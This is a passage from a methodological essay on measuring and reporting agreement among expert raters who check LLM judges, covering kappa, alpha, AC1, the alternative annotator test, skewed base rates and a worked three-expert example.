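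Researchers have similar freedom in how they handle abstentions, pooling, unused categories and averaged ratings. None of the three papers shows any sign that its coefficient was chosen this way. But when a paper reports a single figure, readers can't tell from it whether the researchers chose the coefficient before or after seeing the ratings.

### As good as another expert

Researchers commonly argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. If a second cardiologist would disagree with the first on 10% of answers, it seems unfair to reject a judge for disagreeing just as often. Yan and colleagues go further and treat the agreement between their two physicians, an F1 of 0.89, as the "theoretical upper bound" for their automated grader, which reached 0.76.

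However, a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the experts can agree with each of them more than they agree with each other, so agreement between experts is not an upper bound. In the fixed-accuracy model, on a balanced set with independent errors, the kappa between two raters who are right with probabilities a and b is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). The following table pairs a judge that is right 80% of the time with four panels.

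| Accuracy of each expert | Kappa between experts | Kappa between judge and expert | Does the judge match the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.54 | No |
| 85% | 0.49 | 0.42 | No |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 65% | 0.09 | 0.18 | Yes |

The judge is equally good in every row. It fails with a kappa of 0.54 and passes with one of 0.18, because the standard falls faster than its own score. The verdict in the bottom row is correct in a narrow sense, since the judge is better than those experts. But a test that only ranks the judge against the panel can't show that either is good enough to use. (Comparing a majority vote of judges with single experts, as DistressBench did, makes the test easier still.)

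In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide where it does badly. In one data set, five people decided whether one sentence followed from another. Alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and that of an early Claude model. On the 16% of items where at most three people agreed, the people's alpha was 0.04 and the model's alpha with their majority was 0.37. On the 58% where all five agreed, the figures were 1.00 and 0.83. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create the illusion that the judge matches people.

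Part of that contrast is inevitable, because the researchers selected the unanimous items for their unanimity, so the people's alpha on them had to be 1.00. A sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them too. The split is still useful because the model differed from the unanimous panel on 11% of those items, where it was most likely to be wrong.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the argument into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three annotators, and they suggest 50 to 100 items.

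1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each item, see whether the judge or the left-out expert is closer to the remaining experts. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge wins or ties on a larger share of items than the left-out expert does, after subtracting an allowance from the expert's share. The recommended allowance is 0.20 for experts and 0.10 for crowd workers, since replacing experts saves more money.
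4. Repeat this for every expert and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the experts. Calderon and colleagues accept this because the judge's ratings are cheaper, and say that the allowance should also depend on how serious mistakes would be. But the default is most lenient for experts, whose work often involves the most serious mistakes.

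Disagreement among the experts makes the test easier to pass. With three experts and two categories, whenever the two remaining experts split, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the judge and the left-out expert tie. A judge that tosses a coin has an average raw agreement of 0.50 with the experts. With an allowance of 0.20 and enough items, it passes if the experts' raw agreement with each other is below 0.70, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.40 on a balanced set.

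A ceiling creates a different problem, because a judge can then meet the test's threshold without reading the responses. A judge that marks every response as a pass can trail the experts by no more than the share of responses that all three experts failed, so it can meet the threshold if that share is below 20%.

In one data set that Calderon and colleagues studied, three experts rated the factual consistency of news summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small open model, passed Calderon and colleagues' test on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, even though its scores over the whole data set had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. It did as well as or better than a typical expert on 87% of items. The other models, which gave the top score only about 30% of the time, did so on about 45% of items. Calderon and colleagues present this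 as a nuance that correlation misses, and they propose giving rare ratings more weight when the labels are unbalanced. The weighting seems essential if the judge's job is to find the inconsistent summaries.

### A judge that passed without a verdict

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) used the test more cautiously in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, an evaluation of their own company's search service for scientific papers. A language model answered each of 179 biomedical questions twice, once with ordinary web search and once with Redpine added. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address the claims in an answer key. It found 80.1% of the required claims in the answers with Redpine and 70.2% in those without it.

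Three experts labeled a blinded sample to check the judge. Before the labeling began, Dorm and Vesterbacka chose the statistics and the conditions for calling the judge adequate. Alpha among the experts had to reach 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way label.

| Measure | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, stated or not | 0.53 | |
| Alpha, three-way label | 0.49 | |
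| Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| ICC for the share of claims stated | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Experts beaten in the alternative annotator test | | 3 of 3 |

The judge also matched the expert majority on 90% of the claims that had one. Dorm and Vesterbacka drew no conclusion about whether it was adequate because both alphas were below the floors, although by the usual argument it had done better than a human expert. They explain that the test "gets easier the more a panel disagrees among itself".

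Skew is unlikely to explain much of the shortfall. If the experts used each label about as often as the judge did over all 179 questions, they labelled about 75% of claims "stated", and an alpha of 0.53 means they agreed on about 82% of all claims. At that base rate, the paradox hardly affects kappa or alpha. The same proportions imply an AC1 of about 0.75 for the three-way label, which is above the 0.667 minimum. If the researchers had been free to change coefficients afterwards, they could have reported that the panel met one of its two standards.

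Despite this caution, the headline gain of ten points still comes from the judge. The experts' labels also gave a positive estimate, 15.5 points over all the questions, but the interval ran from −1.9 to 33.0. The experts' alpha varied from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims. It would make sense to trust the judge more in some fields than in others.

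### Clearer rubrics and agreement among judges

Dorm and Vesterbacka ran a second automated judge, a model that gives a verdict on each claim but doesn't generate text. Its alpha with Claude Sonnet 5 on the three-way label was 0.70 to 0.72, well above the experts' 0.49. *Agreement Without Alignment*, the October 2026 experiment with clearer rubrics, shows why it is risky to substitute agreement among judges for expert ratings.

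The study used five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An editor model divided each rubric into clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and rewrote them without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, in the same way. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance and collected 129,770 judge responses on news summaries, medical conversations and ordinary dialogue. The table shows the change from the original rubric to the version with the contested clauses rewritten.

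| Data set | Change in alpha among judges | Change in agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Dialogue | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Agreement with humans is measured by rank correlation for the summaries and dialogue and by F1 for the medical conversations. Only the increase in alpha for the summaries met the study's criteria for an effect. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646 and was 0.074 higher than with the control edits, so targeting the contested clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not increase, and the interval makes a gain of more than about 0.02 unlikely. In all three data sets, agreement with humans was slightly higher after the control edits than after the targeted ones, though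 the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This is probably because an unclear clause has several possible readings, and an editor without human ratings can't determine which one the annotators had in mind. Its edits may lead all the judges to the same wrong reading. The results for medical conversations provide less evidence on this, because the edits affected only 15% of the items. The editor also belonged to the same model family as three of the judges, which may have made it easier for them to agree on its wording.

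In a preliminary check, two judges from different companies agreed on a wrong verdict. They were applying a medical criterion that is met only if the response does not ask the user follow-up questions. Both judges marked it as met for a response that consisted entirely of such questions. One of them correctly explained that the response should fail, then gave the opposite verdict.

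## How to report and interpret expert agreement

An agreement coefficient is easier to choose and harder to misread once researchers have decided what their ratings are supposed to show. Researchers usually use small expert panels to support one of four claims, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Most outputs are acceptable | Each expert's pass rate, raw agreement |
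| A particular output is bad | Specific agreement on fails, compared with the base rate of fails |
| One model beats another | The difference between the models in each expert's own ratings |
| Experts can apply a rubric consistently | Kappa or alpha for each criterion, on items of varied quality |

### Matching the measure to the claim

**Most outputs are acceptable.** If three experts pass 93%, 95% and 97% of a random sample, this claim holds whichever expert the reader trusts, even if they never fail the same response. A low kappa doesn't undermine the claim, but a large gap between the pass rates would, as in the audit where one physician found 1 unjustified catheter and another found 30. De Vet and colleagues call percentage agreement an absolute measure and kappa a relative one, and argue that doctors who want to know how likely a colleague is to give the same answer need the absolute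 measure.

Raw agreement is poor evidence that a particular output is bad. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, one observer says yes to 20 of 100 cases and another always says no. They agree on 80% of cases, but their specific agreement on "yes" is zero.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and pairwise kappas because nearly every verdict on a safety question may be "no". It argues that raw agreement helps to show whether a low alpha or kappa comes from inconsistent judges or from skewed labels. But the York observers' high raw agreement and zero kappa look like an effect of skewed labels, even though one observer never identified a case. Reporting the number of cases that both observers identified would reveal the problem.

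Experts can disagree about many individual responses and still give a sound comparison of two models' average scores. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three annotators gave the same score only 51% of the time, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.71. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.88 for the average score of three such annotators. But averaging doesn't cancel a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. If the same experts rate both models, the most useful check is whether each expert separately prefers the same model.

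Researchers can also lose this information by averaging scores too early. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) had two annotators score the output of three models on German claims. It averaged each annotator's scores across the three models before calculating agreement, so the resulting coefficients can't show whether the annotators ranked the models in the same order.

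To show that experts can apply a rubric consistently, a study needs items that range from bad to good and separate results for each criterion. In *Measurement Without Validity*, the author and three language models coded 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents. Alpha was 0.83 for the question of which agreement coefficient a paper reported, 0.54 for whether the coefficient suited the design, and 0.37 for how the paper's raters were organized. A single pooled figure would have hidden these differences. The paper therefore gives most weight to a finding based on the first question, that 26 of the 55 papers reported no chance-corrected coefficient. Its more contentious estimate is that about 80% used an unsuitable coefficient, reported it incompletely or had none. The paper gives this estimate with its range across the four raters, 61% to 84%.

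### A worked report: three experts and 60 responses

Suppose three experts each pass or fail the same 60 responses. All three pass 54 of them. Of the other six, one expert fails four, two experts fail one, and all three fail one.

Each response has three pairs of ratings, which makes 180 pairs. Both ratings are passes in 166 pairs, both are fails in 4, and the ratings differ in the other 10. Nine of the 180 ratings are fails, so the base rate of fails is 0.05.

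| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (166 + 4) / 180 | 0.94 |
| Fleiss' kappa | (0.944 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) | 0.42 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.415 + 0.585 / 180 | 0.42 |
| AC1 | (0.944 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) | 0.94 |
| Agreement on passes | 2 × 166 / (2 × 166 + 10) | 0.97 |
| Agreement on fails | 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 10) | 0.44 |

A paper could report these ratings as follows, assuming that the individual experts failed two, three and four responses:

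> Three cardiologists independently rated a random sample of 60 responses as pass or fail, with no missing ratings. All three passed 54 responses. Of the other six, four received one fail, one received two, and one received three. Individually, the experts failed two, three and four responses. They were unanimous on 55 responses (92%, Wilson interval 82% to 96%), and raw agreement was 0.94. When one expert passed a response, another also passed it 97% of the time. When one expert failed a response, another also failed it 44% of the time (bootstrap interval 0% to 80%), compared with about 5% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which we chose before collecting the ratings, was 0.42 (bootstrap interval −0.03 to 0.78). These experts would pass most of the model's responses. The sample contains too few fails to show how well they agree on which responses are bad.

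The bootstrap is unreliable with so few fails, as in the 40-response example, but these intervals at least show how little we can conclude from the ratings about bad responses.

A paper that reported only "kappa = 0.42, moderate agreement" would make the experts look divided. Readers might dismiss the pass rate, although any two experts gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Readers also could not tell how much kappa depends on one response. If all three experts had passed the response they all failed, kappa would be 0.14.

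Reporting "AC1 = 0.94, almost perfect agreement" would mislead in the opposite direction. A developer might block the responses that a single expert failed, although another expert would pass more than half of them. AC1 would still be 0.94 without the unanimous fail. If nine fails fell on nine different responses, so that no two experts agreed on a bad one, AC1 would be 0.89 and kappa would be −0.05.

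### Designing the study

Researchers should choose the coefficient and decide what they will do with the result before anyone rates a response. For example, a team might plan to use its experts' fails as training labels only if specific agreement on fails reaches 0.70 and at least 20 responses received a fail, and otherwise to report only pass rates. The right thresholds depend on how much harm a wrong label would do, but the plan has to cover what happens if the panel doesn't meet them. Dorm and Vesterbacka did this in their evaluation of a search service, so they drew no conclusion about their judge.

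*Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* lists five matters to settle at this stage:

- whether the study is about agreement or reliability
- whether it compares different raters or repeated ratings by the same one
- which population the raters represent
- which other factors might explain their ratings
- how the researchers will analyze the data

The guidelines in its title, known as GRRAS, are a 15-item checklist from 2011.

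A random sample from a good model may contain almost no bad responses, so the panel needs some items that are likely to fail. These can be responses from a weaker model, responses with deliberately inserted errors, or responses flagged by an LLM judge. Flagged responses are the least useful on their own, since they include only errors that the judge can detect. The experts should see these items mixed in with the others, without knowing which are which.

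Breast pathology offers a good precedent for correcting agreement figures when a test set overrepresents difficult cases. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) describes a set of 240 biopsies that deliberately included more cases of two rare and difficult diagnoses than pathologists would normally see, and a plan to correct for this in the analysis. In the study that followed, 115 pathologists matched the expert diagnosis in 75% of their interpretations. When the results were weighted by how common each diagnosis is among American women in their fifties who have a biopsy, the figure was 92%.

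The same correction matters for chatbot responses. Suppose a random sample of 60 contains three bad responses, and a researcher adds 40 others, half of them bad. Combining them raises the failure rate from 5% to 23%, and raises the expected kappa of two raters who are each right 95% of the time from 0.45 to 0.75. The researcher should therefore estimate the failure rate from the random sample alone and use the added items to check whether experts recognize the same failures. Neither sample fully reproduces normal work, because clinicians may change their answers when they know they are taking a test, as Oster and colleagues point out.

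Experts should record their ratings independently before discussing them. Oster and colleagues' three experts did so, then met to settle the cases on which they differed. All three had initially agreed on 180 of the 240 cases, a figure that can't be calculated from the final diagnoses. Nair and colleagues likewise calculated agreement from their validators' initial ratings.

Researchers should release the individual ratings, preferably in a file with one row per judgment that gives the response, the criterion, an anonymous code for the expert, and the rating before and after any discussion. Other researchers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer and run the checks that separate skew from real disagreement, most of which are impossible with only a summary figure.

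### What to include in the paper

For a three-expert pass-or-fail panel, the most important figures to report are each expert's number of fails and the number of responses that zero, one, two or three experts failed. *Counting on Consensus* recommends reporting the dispersion of the labels as well as a coefficient, and these counts show that dispersion in one sentence. If the experts used a rubric, readers need separate counts for each criterion. A paper should also describe the experts' background and training.

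Specific agreement is easy to calculate by hand from the counts. For larger data sets, the AGREL package (2019) for R calculates it for every category, with confidence intervals. The documentation of the Agree package includes an example with more than two raters, who judged photographs of 50 women after breast reconstruction.

A paper should report an interval for every coefficient, state whether it treats the experts as fixed or as a sample, and give the number of items and raters behind each figure. *MedSkillAudit* (2026), in which two experts assessed packaged instructions for medical research agents, does much of this well. It reports an ICC of 0.30 for a single rater's score, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.49 and 74 complete pairs. It also reports that the experts' scores differed by 13.8 points on average, that they put 37% of the packages in the same rank, and that their linearly weighted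 kappa was 0.27. But it describes the ICC as "poor-to-fair" and shortly afterwards calls the same human baseline "moderate", so it is better to leave such labels out.

A paper that reports an ICC should name the version. Geijer and colleagues base the choice on whether the same raters scored everything, whether the raters are a sample from a larger group, whether the ICC is for one rater or an average of raters, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement.

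Missing ratings can change the result more than the choice of coefficient. Ten Hove and colleagues found that the R package irr uses every available pair of ratings for alpha but drops incomplete items for most other coefficients. The irrCAC documentation on CRAN includes the data set of four coders and 12 items that Hughes used to test his jackknife. Four items have missing ratings. Alpha is 0.74 when calculated from all available pairs, but 0.65 when calculated from only the eight complete items. A paper should therefore report how many ratings are missing, why they are missing and how the software handled them.

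For graded scores, the paper should name the weights and list every declared category, including unused ones, because AC2 depends on both. Reporting the typical difference between annotators in scale points also helps. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* reports an average alpha of 0.16 and an average AC2 of 0.76 for the same scores. It also reports that the annotators' averaged scores differed by 0.84 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is probably more informative than either coefficient.

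Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist covers further details for studies with LLM judges, such as abstentions. For the human ratings, GRRAS is still a sensible starting point. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a protocol for a systematic review, uses GRRAS as the main basis for judging study quality and adds points such as the range of cases and the handling of missing data.

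### Why one threshold can't serve every coefficient

Many researchers follow Krippendorff in treating an alpha of 0.80 as the minimum for firm conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for judgments of safety or bias, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or compliance. It makes sense to require a higher alpha when mistakes would do more harm. But the panel of three experts, with an alpha of 0.42, meets none of these minimums, and it would meet all of them if they were applied to AC1 instead.

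Applying a threshold only to alpha doesn't solve the problem, because alpha also depends on the mix of items. *Measurement Without Validity* advises researchers whose panel can't reach the threshold to conclude that they haven't defined the concept well enough. That may be right for the psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers, but an alpha of 0.42 based on nine fails doesn't justify that conclusion. The paper's guide to choosing a coefficient is based on the number of raters, the type of scale and any missing ratings, but not on how one-sided the ratings are.

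A better approach is to work out how much error a given level of agreement allows, as *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) proposes. In that study, raters watched a video of a person moving blocks between two compartments and recorded when the person grasped and released each block.

1. Three experts each made 300 measurements, and the researchers averaged them to create a reference.
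2. The researchers simulated 49 kinds of evaluator by adding errors to the reference. Systematic error ranged from zero to six video frames, as did the standard deviation of random error.
3. They simulated each kind 100 times, which produced 4,900 data sets.
4. For each data set, they calculated alpha against the reference and the percentage error in the result they cared about, the total time for the 50 fastest movements.
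5. They fitted a curve to the largest error that occurred at each level of alpha.

Every simulated evaluator had an alpha of at least 0.85, so all of them would have passed a threshold of 0.80, even though errors reached 39%. According to the fitted curve, even an alpha of 0.90 allows an error of about 35%. Beckler and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.985, which limits the error to about 12%. They then tested five newly trained people, all of whom had alphas above 0.90. One fell below the new threshold, and that person's error was relatively high.

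The simulation also shows why the threshold depends on the claim. Random errors lowered alpha but barely changed the total time because, unlike systematic errors, they canceled out over 50 movements. Likewise, a researcher comparing two models' average scores can tolerate more random error than one deciding whether to block a particular response.

The 0.985 figure applies only to this task, and probably had to be so high because the differences in length between movements were large compared with the raters' errors. The 12% limit is still a judgment, but one that users of the results can understand and dispute. The method also treats the experts' average as correct, so it can't detect an error that all three experts shared.

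The same approach works for pass-or-fail ratings. Suppose two experts each wrongly fail 1% of good responses, and their errors are independent. The table shows the expected coefficients depending on what share of bad responses they catch.

| Share of bad responses each expert catches | Kappa, 50% bad | Kappa, 5% bad | Kappa, 1% bad | AC1, 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
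| 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.96 |

A team that needs each expert to catch at least 70% of bad responses should require a kappa of about 0.53 if 5% of responses are bad, but only 0.28 if 1% are. No AC1 threshold would work, because two experts also agree when they both miss an error, so experts who catch 30% of bad responses agree exactly as often as experts who catch 70%. These kappa values assume a large sample. A panel with nine fails could not tell whether its true kappa was 0.53 or 0.17.

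*Counting on Consensus* also mentions repeating the rating exercise and using the results as a benchmark instead of a fixed threshold. This would be expensive with specialists, but even a small second panel would give direct evidence of whether other experts agree.

### One standard coefficient or several?

Hayes and Krippendorff wanted researchers to adopt alpha as a standard because it suits almost any study design. A standard would also stop researchers from choosing the highest of several values. Ten Hove and colleagues, who found 20 coefficients in one R package, find it hard to justify preferring any of them. They argue that statisticians must first agree on what inter-rater reliability means.

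Geijer and colleagues instead suggest reporting two or more measures, which should lead to the same conclusion. But the three-expert panel's kappa of 0.42 and AC1 of 0.94 lead to different conclusions, so reporting both would leave readers to guess which one to believe. Adding PABAK (0.89) would only restate the raw agreement.

The best compromise is to report one coefficient, chosen in advance, along with specific agreement on the rarer verdict and the full counts. The four counts 54, 4, 1 and 1 are enough to calculate raw agreement, Fleiss' kappa, alpha, AC1, PABAK and specific agreement on each verdict. Only Cohen's kappa also requires knowing which expert gave each rating. A field could adopt alpha as its standard so that readers always know which coefficient to look for. However, alphas from two studies would be comparable only if the studies had similar base rates, which readers can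 check from the counts.
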